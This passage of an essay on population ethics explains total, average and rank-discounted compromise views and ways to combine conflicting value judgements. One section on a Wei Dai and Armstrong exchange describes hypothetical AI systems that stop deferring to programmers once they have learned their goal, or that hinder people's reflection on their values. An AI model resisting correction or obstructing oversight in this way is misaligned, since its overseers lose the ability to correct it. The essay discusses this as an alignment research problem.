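# Combining Total, Average and Compromise Views in Population Ethics: Rounding, Weighted Sums, Equal Weights and the Smooth Minimum

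## The problem and the three theories

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. It bears on whether to have a child, how much to spend on preventing human extinction, and how to judge a climate policy that will change the size of future generations. When the same people will exist whatever anyone does, a utilitarian can rank outcomes by adding up their welfare. When the number of people varies, adding up welfare and averaging it produce different rankings. Philosophers have defended both methods and many theories in between.

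In May 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used this disagreement to raise a problem about how an artificial intelligence might work out a person's values. He imagined someone who has never seriously thought about population ethics. A hundred simulations each introduce the subject to this person in a slightly different way, then ask for an opinion. In 45 runs the person endorses total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. In 15 the person chooses average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, and in the other 40 some compromise theory. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing left to find out, so the split is an ambiguity in the person's values.

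Armstrong named four ways to turn the hundred answers into one ranking of outcomes. Rounding adopts the most frequently endorsed theory, here the total view, and drops the rest. A weighted sum puts the theories on a common scale, multiplies their scores by 45, 15 and 40, and adds them. Equal weighting is the same sum with every weight set to 1. A smooth minimum keeps the 45-15-40 weights but pulls the result towards the lowest score. He regards all four as valid because nothing in the case determines how to resolve the ambiguity. How much the choice matters depends on how much the three theories differ.

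### Total and average utilitarianism

Suppose that n people ever live in some outcome, and write their lifetime welfare as u₁, u₂, and so on up to uₙ. A positive number stands for a life worth living and a negative number for a life not worth living. Then:

Total = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Average = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that the total view makes sense only with a fixed zero point. The average view doesn't need one, because moving the zero point shifts every average by the same amount.

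Henry Sidgwick saw in the nineteenth century that the total and average views can favour different population sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his observation that utilitarian principles favour letting a population grow past the point at which average happiness is greatest. In 1984 Derek Parfit drew out the uncomfortable consequence and named it the repugnant conclusion. His wording, which Ryberg reproduces in *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), starts with any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. The total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and any population of more than a trillion people at level 1 has a higher total.

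*Population Ethics*, an introductory article on the utilitarian approaches, collects several replies from defenders of the total view. One is that people are bad at judging how very many small amounts add up. Another is that they tend to picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. A growing number of ethicists accept the conclusion outright.

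The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, since no number of extra lives at 1 can make up for a fall in the average. But on this view, adding a life improves the world only if that life is better than the existing average. If an eleventh person at 90 joins ten people at 100, the average drops to about 99, so the world becomes worse, even though the newcomer has an excellent life and harms nobody. And if the only person in existence suffers at −100, adding a million people who suffer at −99 counts as an improvement.

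Together, these implications lead to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding bad lives is sometimes better than adding good ones. If we start again with ten people at 100, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 90.8, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 83.5. The average view therefore favours adding the one life not worth living over adding the two worth living. *Population Ethics* reports that the view has very little support among moral philosophers, and cases like these are the reason.

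### The compromise theory

Armstrong's own suggestion for the compromise is a discounted sum. Line up everyone who ever lives from the lowest lifetime welfare to the highest, so that u₁ is the worst-off person and uₙ the best-off. Choose a discount factor g between 0 and 1. Then:

Score = u₁ + g·u₂ + g²·u₃ + … + gⁿ⁻¹·uₙ

The worst-off person counts in full, the next a little less, and the best-off least of all. Raising anyone's welfare raises the score. When g is very close to 1, the discounts hardly matter for a population of moderate size, and the theory approaches the total view.

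Adding a person changes the score in a way that depends on their place in the line. Someone better off than everybody else goes to the end, moves nobody, and raises the score if their welfare is positive. Someone with negative welfare always lowers it. Someone with positive welfare who is not the best off can also lower it. Suppose g is 0.99 and a world's only inhabitant has welfare 1000. If we add a person with welfare 1, the newcomer takes first place, the original inhabitant moves to second, and the score becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1000 = 991. Adding a life worth living has therefore made the outcome worse by 9.

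The same reasoning applies to anyone who enters at the bottom. Everyone else moves back one place, so the old score V falls to g·V, and the newcomer adds their own welfare u. The addition is an improvement only if u is greater than (1 − g)·V. With g at 0.99, the newcomer's welfare has to exceed one hundredth of the existing score, which is 10 in this example.

So under the compromise theory, too, a new life must exceed some level of welfare to raise the score, though that level is usually much lower than under the average view. In some cases this leads to the sadistic conclusion. Ten people at 100 score 956. Adding one person at −1 lowers the score to 946, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 939. Armstrong accepts this but argues that the label is misleading, because both options are losses and the theory only ranks the smaller loss higher.

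A reader raised a more worrying case, in which an unimaginably large number of people turn out to have once lived in bliss in a distant galaxy. Their score would be very large, close to their level of welfare divided by (1 − g), so the rule above would set the threshold for any further birth at almost their level of welfare. The theory would then imply that humanity ought to stop having children because of strangers it will never meet. Armstrong answered that one can set to zero the welfare of people whom no decision can affect, but conceded that this makes the theory somewhat less elegant. The sum does at least give no reason to kill people with decent lives ahead of them. It covers everyone who ever lives, so killing someone leaves them in the line and only takes away the welfare they would have had.

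Armstrong put the formula forward as an example that is good enough for many discussions, not as a theory he endorses. He thinks a genuine population ethics would be more complicated and would need a greater asymmetry between ending a life and not starting one.

### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

The example has a better pedigree than Armstrong's modesty suggests, because two economists had already worked out the mathematics of a more general version. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, define rank-discounted utilitarianism by the sum

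g·(f(u₁) − f(c)) + g²·(f(u₂) − f(c)) + … + gⁿ·(f(uₙ) − f(c))

with people again in order from worst-off to best-off. The function f converts welfare into value and can, for instance, make extra welfare count for less in a life that already goes well. The critical level c is a level of welfare at or above zero. Adding a person at exactly c changes nothing, provided that nobody in the existing population is above c. Let f leave welfare as it is and set c to zero, and the formula turns into Armstrong's, apart from one extra factor of g on every term, which alters no ranking.

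Because the two match, Asheim and Zuber's proofs for every f and c also apply to Armstrong's example. Their central observation is that adding people at a given level of welfare has a bounded effect. With g at 0.99, the multipliers 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on never add up to more than 100, however many people there are. Any number of people at welfare 1 therefore score less than 100, while ten people at welfare 100 score 956, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the very sadistic conclusion, on which any population of terrible lives is better than some sufficiently large population of good ones.

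Asheim and Zuber derive their formula from seven axioms. The most important requires that, whenever one population is better than another, there is some welfare level such that arbitrarily large populations in which everyone has that level rank between the two. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, later showed that this axiom rules out the repugnant conclusion given some uncontroversial background criteria, without the other new axioms. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion acceptable therefore has reason to question this axiom.

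The order in which lives are discounted matters as much as the discount itself. In 1991 Theodore Sider described geometrism, which discounts positive lives from the best-off downwards. As Pivato points out in *Rank-additive Population Axiology*, both theories are bounded, but only rank-discounting is averse to inequality. In an example from Greaves, Jim has welfare 100 and Bob has 20, and a transfer of 40 would leave them both at 60. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both theories, the transfer raises Armstrong's sum from 119 to 119.4 but lowers Sider's from 119.8 to 119.4. Geometrism therefore ranks the equal outcome as worse, even though total welfare is the same. Sider offered geometrism only as a counterexample to the claim that every theory with diminishing returns to population must sometimes count a harmless extra good life as a loss. Rank-discounting does sometimes count such a life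 as a loss, as the person at welfare 1 in Armstrong's example shows.

Asheim and Zuber show that as g approaches 1, their criterion approaches the critical-level version of the total view, or the plain total view when c is zero and f leaves welfare unchanged. As g approaches 0, it gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, with the second worst-off breaking ties, then the third, and so on. This limit differs from the average view, despite the name "compromise". For example, nine people at 110 and one at 10 have an average of 100, so the average view ranks them well above ten people at 50. With g at 0.1, the compromise scores are 22 for the unequal group and 56 for the equal one. Even if g stays the same, the comparison between two populations comes to depend on their worst-off members when both are copied enough times.

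### Why no theory escapes unwelcome results

Parfit hoped for a fourth theory with none of these defects and gave it the placeholder name Theory X. His mere addition paradox shows why such a theory is hard to find.

A population starts with ten people at welfare level 100. Adding ten more at 80, without making anyone worse off, hardly seems to make things worse. Moving everyone to 91 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the average from 90 to 91 and removes the inequality. The two steps can be repeated, each time doubling the population with newcomers at four fifths of the current level and then moving everyone to 91 per cent of the level before the newcomers were added. Each step looks harmless or better without assuming the total view, yet the sequence ends with a vast population of lives barely worth living.

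Each theory must either rule out a step in the sequence or lead to its conclusion. The total view permits every step. The average view rules out the first addition, because it lowers the average from 100 to 90. The compromise theory with g at 0.99 permits the additions when the existing population is 10, 20, 40, 80 and (only just) 160, but rules out the addition at 320. That is perhaps a more sensible place to stop, but the people added at that stage would still have lives well worth living and harm nobody.

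Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions. An equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other (egalitarian dominance). For some number of people, lifting that many from barely good lives to very good ones is at least as good as giving one person a slight gain (general non-extreme priority). Bringing one person down slightly is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to that same level (non-elitism). For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones (weak non-sadism). Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones (weak quality addition). Each condition seems almost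 undeniable, and Arrhenius chose them to be weaker and harder to reject than the conditions in earlier theorems.

The total view violates weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives outweigh any amount of suffering. The average view violates weak non-sadism. So does the compromise theory, because Asheim and Zuber can secure that condition only when f has an upper bound, and Armstrong's raw sum has none. The compromise theory also violates general non-extreme priority. Suppose 2,500 people are at 1, one person is at −10, and ten more people could go from 1 to 100. Those ten come so late in the ranking that raising all of them adds only about a hundred-millionth of a point, while raising the one sufferer from −10 to −9.99 adds a hundredth of a point. With enough people at 1, the sufferer's small gain would outweigh raising any fixed number of people to excellent lives.

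Some philosophers take the theorems as a reason to accept the repugnant conclusion. Greaves notes that every such theorem so far includes a condition ruling out that conclusion or a close relative, so accepting it is a way out of all of them. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021) widens the definition to cover cases with an unaffected group of people in the background, and proves that any plausible ranking then implies some instance of the repugnant conclusion. If this is right, the conclusion cannot count against the total view in particular. Others question the theorems' assumptions about the scale of welfare. Philosophers have not reached agreement, and it is reasonable to be undecided.

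### Four populations

Take four invented populations, W, X, Y and Z, as the outcomes to rank. Within each one everybody has the same welfare.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average | Compromise (g = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 956 |
| X | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 30 | 1,185 |
| Y | 200 | 11 | 2,200 | 11 | 953 |
| Z | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 100 |

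The total view ranks them Z, Y, X, W, and the average view ranks them in the opposite order. The compromise theory ranks X first, then W narrowly ahead of Y, with Z far behind. None of the three theories ranks Y first; it is second on the total view and third on the other two.

When everyone in a population has the same welfare, all three theories score it by multiplying each person's welfare by some measure of headcount. The total view uses the actual number of people, and the average view always uses 1. The compromise theory uses (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), which starts close to the actual number and then flattens. It counts the 10 people in W as 9.6, the 50 in X as 39.5, the 200 in Y as 86.6, and the 2,500 in Z as just under 100. Going from W to X multiplies this effective headcount by about 4.1 and cuts welfare to three tenths, so the score rises. Going from X to Y multiplies it by 2.2 and cuts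 welfare to little more than a third, so the score falls. Going from Y to Z increases it by only about 15% and cuts welfare to an eleventh, so the score falls again.

This flattening makes "compromise" a fair name for Armstrong's sum, at least for populations without inequality. Greaves describes a family of variable value theories, which multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises and levels off. They behave like the total view when populations are small and like the average view when they are large. Armstrong's sum is a theory of this kind when everyone has the same welfare.

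The total view's ranking also depends heavily on where the zero point is set. Suppose a life must reach 2 on the present scale before it is worth living. Z then becomes 2,500 lives at −1, and its total drops from 2,500 to −2,500, which moves it from best to worst. The average view's ranking does not change.

The compromise theory has a further dependence, on g. These are its scores for the same four populations under other discount factors:

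| g | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 651 | 298 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 956 | 1,185 | 953 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 996 | 1,464 | 1,995 | 918 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 1,496 | 2,178 | 2,212 |

A different population is best in each row: W at 0.9, X at 0.99, Y at 0.999 and Z at 0.9999. Armstrong says only that the person endorses some compromise theory in 40 of the hundred runs. Unless g is specified, those 40 answers could favor any of the four populations.

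## What the hundred answers represent

The missing discount factor is one example of a wider problem. Anyone turning the hundred answers into a ranking may lack facts, face an ambiguity that no fact would settle, or have to supply detail that the person never gave. Armstrong calls these problems uncertainty, fuzziness and extrapolation, respectively.

Uncertainty is ignorance about the world, such as when a planner doesn't know whether a policy leads to population X or population Y, and learning more removes it. Fuzziness is an ambiguity in the person's values themselves. If someone endorses the total view after one introduction and a compromise after another, a complete scan of their brain would show only that they do both, and somebody would still have to decide what that implies about their values. Extrapolation choices turn incomplete examples into a full ranking. Two such choices are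 fixing g at 0.99 and assuming that a person who wants more people, but not whatever the consequences, has Armstrong's formula in mind rather than another compromise.

Armstrong explains the difference with image recognition. Engineers train a program on photographs that people have labelled "dog" or "not dog". The labels don't fully determine where the boundary lies for new pictures, so it depends partly on the engineers' design decisions. Some concern fuzziness, such as whether the program must classify every ambiguous animal or may leave it ambiguous. Others are more complicated, such as how to correct for an unrepresentative set of photographs. A good program will also sometimes contradict the people who labelled its photographs. Armstrong and his colleagues consistently misidentified one picture of a cat, and people might label a close friend a dog if the friend held up a sign saying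 that the label would secure the friend's release. Similarly, a good account of someone's population ethics may have to overrule some of the hundred answers.

### Frequencies and credences

Work on moral uncertainty usually starts from credences. A credence of 45% in the total view is a degree of belief that the total view is true, whereas the 45 in Armstrong's case is the number of runs in which the person endorses it. These counts can be very different from the person's credences. Suppose that in every run the person thinks the total view 45% likely to be true, the average view 15% and the compromise 40%, and endorses the most likely one. The person then endorses the total view all hundred times. Or suppose that each presentation leaves the person fully convinced of one theory. The counts can then be 45, 15 and 40 even though the person's credences are always 0 or 1.

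For a single decision, the distinction may make no difference. Armstrong points out that a very fuzzy mixture of theories looks like the utility function of somebody who is very uncertain, and a sum with weights of 45, 15 and 40 gives the same result on either reading. The readings differ when the person could learn something, because someone with credences might hear a convincing argument against the average view and lower their credence in it from 15% to 2%. Armstrong stipulates that his person will make no such discovery.

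On the credence reading, one of the theories may be true, and a sensible procedure limits the damage if the person relies on the wrong one. On the fuzzy reading, no theory is the wrong one to rely on, and the choice of procedure partly settles what the person values. Several familiar arguments about moral uncertainty therefore fail on the fuzzy reading. One can't defend following the most likely theory as the best chance of acting rightly, or defend a weighted sum as an ordinary expected value, because the weights aren't probabilities that the theories are true. The usual argument for putting off irreversible decisions until we know more also fails, though a person might still want to keep options open in case their values change.

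Other arguments do not depend on there being a hidden truth. Whatever the weights mean, adding scores from different theories requires a common scale, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous for large populations can outweigh the others. Arguments that a person should have one consistent ranking, so that they don't undo their own choices and end up worse off, also still apply. So do arguments from fairness, which treat the theories as parties with claims. Nick Bostrom's proposal to imagine a parliament where delegates of moral theories bargain would work just as well if seats were assigned by how often each theory is endorsed.

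The fuzzy reading takes a position on the nature of morality. A critic of Armstrong's wider project objected that if total utilitarianism were simply true, a scheme that gave it control over only a small fraction of the universe's resources would be terrible. Armstrong replied that he finds such moral truths very unlikely, but would take strong evidence for them into account. This seems to me a real drawback of his stipulation, because "there is nothing left to find out" is a claim about ethics as well as about the person.

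### The exchange behind the distinction

Armstrong drew the distinction in answer to a criticism of an earlier proposal. In April 2019, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong 2019) considered how to stop an AI from optimising a flawed statement of what people want. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes the vases, which its designers also valued but forgot to mention. Armstrong suggested treating the baby as one example of what people care about. If the robot estimates that people value one unfamiliar object in six, at 10 points each, its best route loses 9 points for time and runs over two unknown objects, for a total expected loss of about 12.3. If it learns that people keep underestimating how many things they value, and raises the estimate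 to one in three, it runs over only one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked whether this would run into the same problem as earlier attempts to use uncertainty to make an AI cautious. He pointed to a post by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor on corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Taylor had considered several ways to formalise people's uncertainty about their own utility functions and concluded that none would make an AI corrigible.

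A designer makes an AI uncertain about its goal and tells it that people know more about that goal than it does. While this is true, the AI has a reason to defer to people, but it also has a reason to learn the goal by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If the designer wrote the learning rule badly, the AI ends up confident in the wrong goal. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes such an AI as extracting every update its formula allows and then ignoring the programmers. The designers wanted something closer to humility, where the AI recognizes that the formula itself might be wrong.

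Armstrong answered that he was not assuming people have a utility function for the AI to discover. The fuzziness would remain even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. In the population case, further observation would never change the 45-15-40 split to 100-0-0.

Wei Dai then asked why a permanently fuzzy goal wouldn't waste astronomical resources on "values that we might have but actually don't". That phrase assumes the credence reading, since on the fuzzy reading the person has no single set of actual values behind the split. But the objection doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose the person reflects for ten years and settles on the total view. A system still working from the old split would then pursue something they reject. Wei Dai added that such a system would also have a motive to hinder their reflection. He concluded that its safety would depend mostly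 on whatever let people shut it down.

Armstrong's reply therefore addresses only part of the criticism. Lasting fuzziness prevents a system from becoming certain of one theory, but it gives the system no reason to accept correction. Armstrong acknowledged this, describing the approach as closer to designing limited-impact AI than corrigible AI. He accepted some loss from fuzziness in order to guard against maximising the wrong thing.

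### One person at different times

A commenter on the population case asked whether the frequencies could be spread over time, with one person in place of the hundred simulations. This person sometimes does what is best for the total and at other times what is best for the average. Should an AI describe the person as following different utility functions on different days, and then blend those functions?

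The blend would describe such a person poorly. They would pay a small fee to exchange a plan leading to W for one leading to Z on a day when they favour the total view, then pay to change back on a day when they favour the average view. Somebody with a single blended ranking would never do both. The commenter argued that a weighted mixture can guide an AI's decisions but can't also serve as its model of how people behave.

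Armstrong replied that he starts from partial models, meaning the judgements people make in their own thinking that one outcome is better than another or that some action was a mistake. He doesn't start from behaviour, because behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. This explains why he counts endorsements rather than choices. But if someone changes their mind between Monday and Tuesday, the right response might be to ask which day's judgement they stand by, and Armstrong's reply doesn't explain why changes of mind between simulations call for blending instead.

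### Precise rankings and fuzzy attitudes

Economists face a similar problem when they measure the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent. The standard theory requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists who practise "preference purification" assign inconsistent people the consistent preferences they would have if they were rational, and use those to measure what is good for them by their own standards.

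Johanna Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have precise preferences but denies that this makes their welfare precise. Rationality may require someone to settle on one consistent ranking without determining which, because several might fit their existing attitudes equally well. In that case, their welfare is indeterminate within some range until they adopt one.

One source of this indeterminacy is vague desire. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may see no difference between neighbouring flats in a long series, though the first is clearly tacky and the last clearly tasteful. A second source, closer to population ethics, is indeterminacy in how to weigh desires that may each be precise. Thoma describes three flats that differ in size, commute and closeness to nature. Flat D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute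 and nature. A person who counts advantages will therefore prefer D to C, E to D and C to E, which is a cycle. To be consistent, they must weigh the advantages in another way, but their attitudes may not determine which.

Calling the person indifferent doesn't help, because an indifferent person has an exact point at which one option starts to beat another, and a person with unsettled attitudes may not. For example, on the total view, exactly 1,000 lives at welfare 1 would be as good as population W, while the average and compromise theories imply that no number would be enough. Someone who endorses each theory some of the time has no basis for naming a figure.

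Thoma warns that when a person's attitudes are incomplete, analysts tend to fill the gaps with their own values. Writers on consumer choice often assume that people really prefer the healthier of two snacks, and some methods for correcting risky choices impose neutrality towards risk. There may be good reasons for both practices, but the result no longer measures only what the person wants. Her argument applies to all four of Armstrong's procedures, including the fuzzier ones, because each produces a complete and precise ranking from attitudes that don't contain one. Armstrong says openly that defining the person's "actual" opinion is up to us, so the argument doesn't refute him, but it does count against anyone who presents the output as a discovery about the person.

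She sees two ways out. The first is to let the measure be indeterminate, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do. Their framework ranks one option above another when the person prefers it consistently across contexts, and otherwise may give no ranking. Applied to the three theories, it would rank ten people at 110 above ten people at 100, because all three agree. But it would not rank any of W, X, Y and Z above another, because the total and average views disagree about every pair. The second is to choose a precise ranking on grounds beyond the person's attitudes, openly and under democratic control. Anyone who must choose among the four populations is likely to need the second.

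### Who chooses the presentations

Armstrong asks for "reasonable" presentations, so somebody has to decide which ones qualify. In his wider research programme, he excludes situations where an adviser could produce almost any answer, with drugs or brain surgery as the extreme cases, and he doesn't want the AI itself to manipulate the definition. Those limits still leave much of the decision open.

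Suppose there are two kinds of fair introduction. One begins with the repugnant conclusion, and 20% of the runs that use it end with the total view, 25% with the average view and 55% with the compromise. The other begins with the average view's implication that adding miserable people to an even more miserable world can improve it, and the shares are 70%, 5% and 25% respectively. Fifty runs of each give Armstrong's 45-15-40. With 57 of the first kind and 43 of the second, the expected shares become 41.5, 16.4 and 42.1, which puts the compromise ahead. This shift comes entirely from the mix of introductions and is separate from any sampling error in the gap between 45 and 40.

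These figures are invented, but experiments show that presentation matters. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 461 Americans compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger population at a lower level, on a scale where 0 was neutral. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. Answers ran from 1, favouring the higher average, to 7, favouring the higher total.

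| Larger population | Mean answer, first reaction | Mean answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved every mean towards the total view, and in the second row the mean crossed the midpoint. Someone who designs the hundred presentations and regards careful thought as part of being reasonable will therefore probably choose to give the total view more weight, and that choice may be right. But reflection didn't turn the participants into total utilitarians. Even after it, their mean answer favoured 1,000 people at 100 over a billion at 50, although the second population's total is 500,000 times as large.

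Two companion experiments varied total and average happiness one at a time. When 789 participants compared populations with the same level of happiness, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, with a mean of 5.12 out of 7, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, with a mean of 3.71. A strict follower of the average view would have been indifferent throughout. When 825 participants compared populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40, they clearly preferred the higher average, whereas a strict follower of the total view would have been indifferent. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people care about both total and average happiness.

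The wording of a question can matter as much as an instruction to reflect. When asked what share of a world's people must be extremely happy, rather than extremely unhappy, for the world to be better than no world at all, 474 participants answered about 75% on average, or three happy people for each unhappy one. In another experiment, 369 participants judged adding one happy person to be about as good as adding one unhappy person was bad, which suggests equal weights. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that campaigns against suffering, cites related work in which people required roughly a hundred happy people for each unhappy one when considering whether to push a button to create a new world.

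Some of the variation may come from confusion. In the experiment on reflection, 159 of the 622 recruits failed a question about what level 0 meant, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. On that reading, a life at 50 might be barely worth living, and the total view would then imply something quite different. Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the question, but found the same pattern when they included them. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal, but the pattern also held among those who did the arithmetic correctly.

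These experiments compare different people under different instructions, whereas Armstrong imagines one person under all of them, so they don't measure the frequencies in his case. A mean near the midpoint could also come either from people who hold a compromise view or from a group split between the total and average views. David Reinstein, summarising two reviews that the Unjournal commissioned, calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up. One reviewer expected answers to depend on which populations were presented, and the other raised doubts that might make any exercise of this kind less meaningful.

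### Preferences about the procedure

Armstrong also concedes that it is unrealistic to start from weights on finished theories. People mostly start with partial preferences, or with examples of right and wrong behaviour in a narrow range of circumstances. Someone may be glad that a friend had a third child, dislike the thought of an overcrowded planet and feel that human extinction would be terrible, without having a formula that covers all three. Turning such reactions into 45 votes for the total view requires many choices about how to extrapolate from them, before anyone chooses between rounding and adding.

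Asking the person how to resolve the conflict might not settle it. Armstrong calls such higher-order wishes meta-preferences and sets them aside in the population case, saying they are probably ambiguous in a similar way. If each run ended by asking which of the four procedures to use, the answers might split 40-30-20-10, and someone would then need a way to combine the four procedures.

Armstrong stops this regress in his research programme by starting from a default method and letting strongly held meta-preferences change it. He compares this to starting the design of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, expecting to change most of it later. He admits that the threshold at which a meta-preference is strong enough to change the method is somewhat arbitrary. When a critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight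 to their ordinary preferences in those cases. Someone other than the people concerned would then have to judge which cases those are.

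## Putting the theories on a common scale

All of Armstrong's procedures except rounding need a common scale, and the raw scores for W, X, Y and Z don't share one. The total view's scores range over 1,500 points and the average view's over 99, but this doesn't show that the choice matters fifteen times as much on the total view.

Decision theorists treat a utility function as a record of preferences, including preferences between gambles. If somebody is indifferent between one population for certain and a coin toss between two others, the first population's score must lie halfway between the other two scores. Such preferences determine how large one gap between scores is relative to another, but they don't determine the zero point or the unit, just as the weather doesn't determine whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of one theory's scores doesn't change which option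 wins in a weighted sum, because it raises every option's sum equally (a smooth minimum does need a fixed zero). But multiplying those scores by a constant can change which option wins.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show this with two populations. A has 4 people at welfare 50, and B has 16 people at welfare 25. The total view scores them 200 and 400, and the average view scores them 50 and 25. For someone who gives each view a credence of one half, B scores higher by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But multiplying the average view's scores by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, leaves the preferences they represent exactly the same, and A then scores higher by about 12.5 million.

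### Whether the units can be compared

Some philosophers conclude that the scores of different theories can't be compared at all. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argues that each moral theory has its own standard of what is mild or strong, and that there is no shared one. On this view, we can't justify avoiding an action by saying that it is only mildly right according to the most plausible theory but seriously wrong according to a less plausible one, even though avoiding it seems cautious. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote John Broome's version of this point for population ethics, which is that each theory values a change in population in its own units, so expected values can rarely help someone who is uncertain which theory is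 right.

Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* compares the total and average views using a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we add the two views' raw scores, weighted by a person's confidence in each, the policy comes out ahead unless that person is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. Hedden calls this result crazy. Multiplying the average view's scores by some large number lowers the threshold. But for a given fall in average happiness, the combined ranking will still follow the average view when the population increase is small and switch to the total view once the increase is large enough. The multiplier only determines where the switch happens, and Hedden finds nothing in either theory that favours one point over another.

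One reply is to find outcomes that have the same value on each theory and use them to set a common unit. Greaves and Ord call this the content-based approach. It works well for the total view and a presentist view on which only people who exist now count. A year of good health for somebody alive today has value on both views, and it is natural to suppose that it has the same value on both and that they differ only about future people. Tarsney defends a modest version, which compares theories only when they share principles strong enough to support a comparison.

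The total and average views agree on the relative sizes of value gaps in too many cases to fix a single common unit. Take three worlds with one inhabitant each, at welfare 10, 4 and 2. On both views, the gap between the first two worlds is three times the gap between the last two, so we could set the unit by treating the two views' scores as equal here. But the views also agree on that ratio when each world has two inhabitants at those levels. The worlds then score 20, 8 and 4 on the total view but still 10, 4 and 2 on the average view, so no single multiplier makes the scores match in both cases.

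The choice can decide which population comes out best, even among the four. Suppose we give the total and average views equal weight and leave out the compromise. If we treat the two views as agreeing about populations of k people, we multiply every average by k, so the sum is 1,000 + 100k for W and 2,500 + k for Z. Z has the highest sum of the four when k is 15 or less, and W does when k is 16 or more, but nobody has a reason to think that the theories agree about populations of 15 rather than 16.

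A second reply is that all theories already share a single scale. On this universal-scale approach, there are many total views, which rank outcomes identically but differ in how much is at stake if they are true, and a person has some credence in each. The approach explains how comparisons between theories can be meaningful, but not how to find the right one.

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, holds that comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what an uncertain person ought to do, and don't exist independently of it. Jacob Ross had earlier suggested inferring the comparisons from judgements about what such a person ought to do. For instance, suppose someone divides their credence between the total and average views, and thinks they should switch from W to Z once their credence in the total view exceeds 40%. Then a unit of average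 welfare must be worth about 10 units of total welfare, because 0.4 × 1,500 is about equal to 0.6 × 99 × 10. Hedden objects that this is circular, because we wanted a common scale to work out what the person should do, and the method begins with judgements about what they should do. He has few such judgements himself, and Armstrong's person is unlikely to have more.

The remaining approach, the structural one, ignores what the theories are about and adjusts each set of scores until some statistical feature, such as the distance from the best option to the worst, is the same for every theory. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that such a rule could serve as an account of how theories really compare, as a correction to stop high-stakes theories from dominating, or as a fair way to reach agreement between theories that have no true common scale. The last purpose fits Armstrong's case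 best because there are no hidden facts to recover, so the sceptics' main claim is only a minor problem for him. Their complaint about arbitrariness still applies, because there are several structural rules to choose from.

### Four rules

Write u for one theory's score for an option, and min, max and mean for its lowest, highest and average scores across the available options. The four rules are:

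Min-max: (u − min) / (max − min)

Mean-max: (u − mean) / (max − mean)

Variance: (u − mean) / σ, where σ² is the average of (u − mean)² across the options

Mean difference: (u − mean) / δ, where δ is the average of |u(a) − u(b)| when a and b are options picked at random, possibly the same one twice

Only the divisors matter for a weighted sum, since subtracting a constant from a theory's scores never changes which option has the highest total. A theory that scores every option the same would require dividing by zero, but it can be left out because it can't affect the choice.

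Min-max is the oldest of these. Writers on social choice call it the zero-one rule, and in 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories, the principle of equity among moral theories. Andrew Sepielli introduced mean-max as an objection to min-max, asking why anyone should equalise the maximum and minimum instead of, say, the mean and the maximum.

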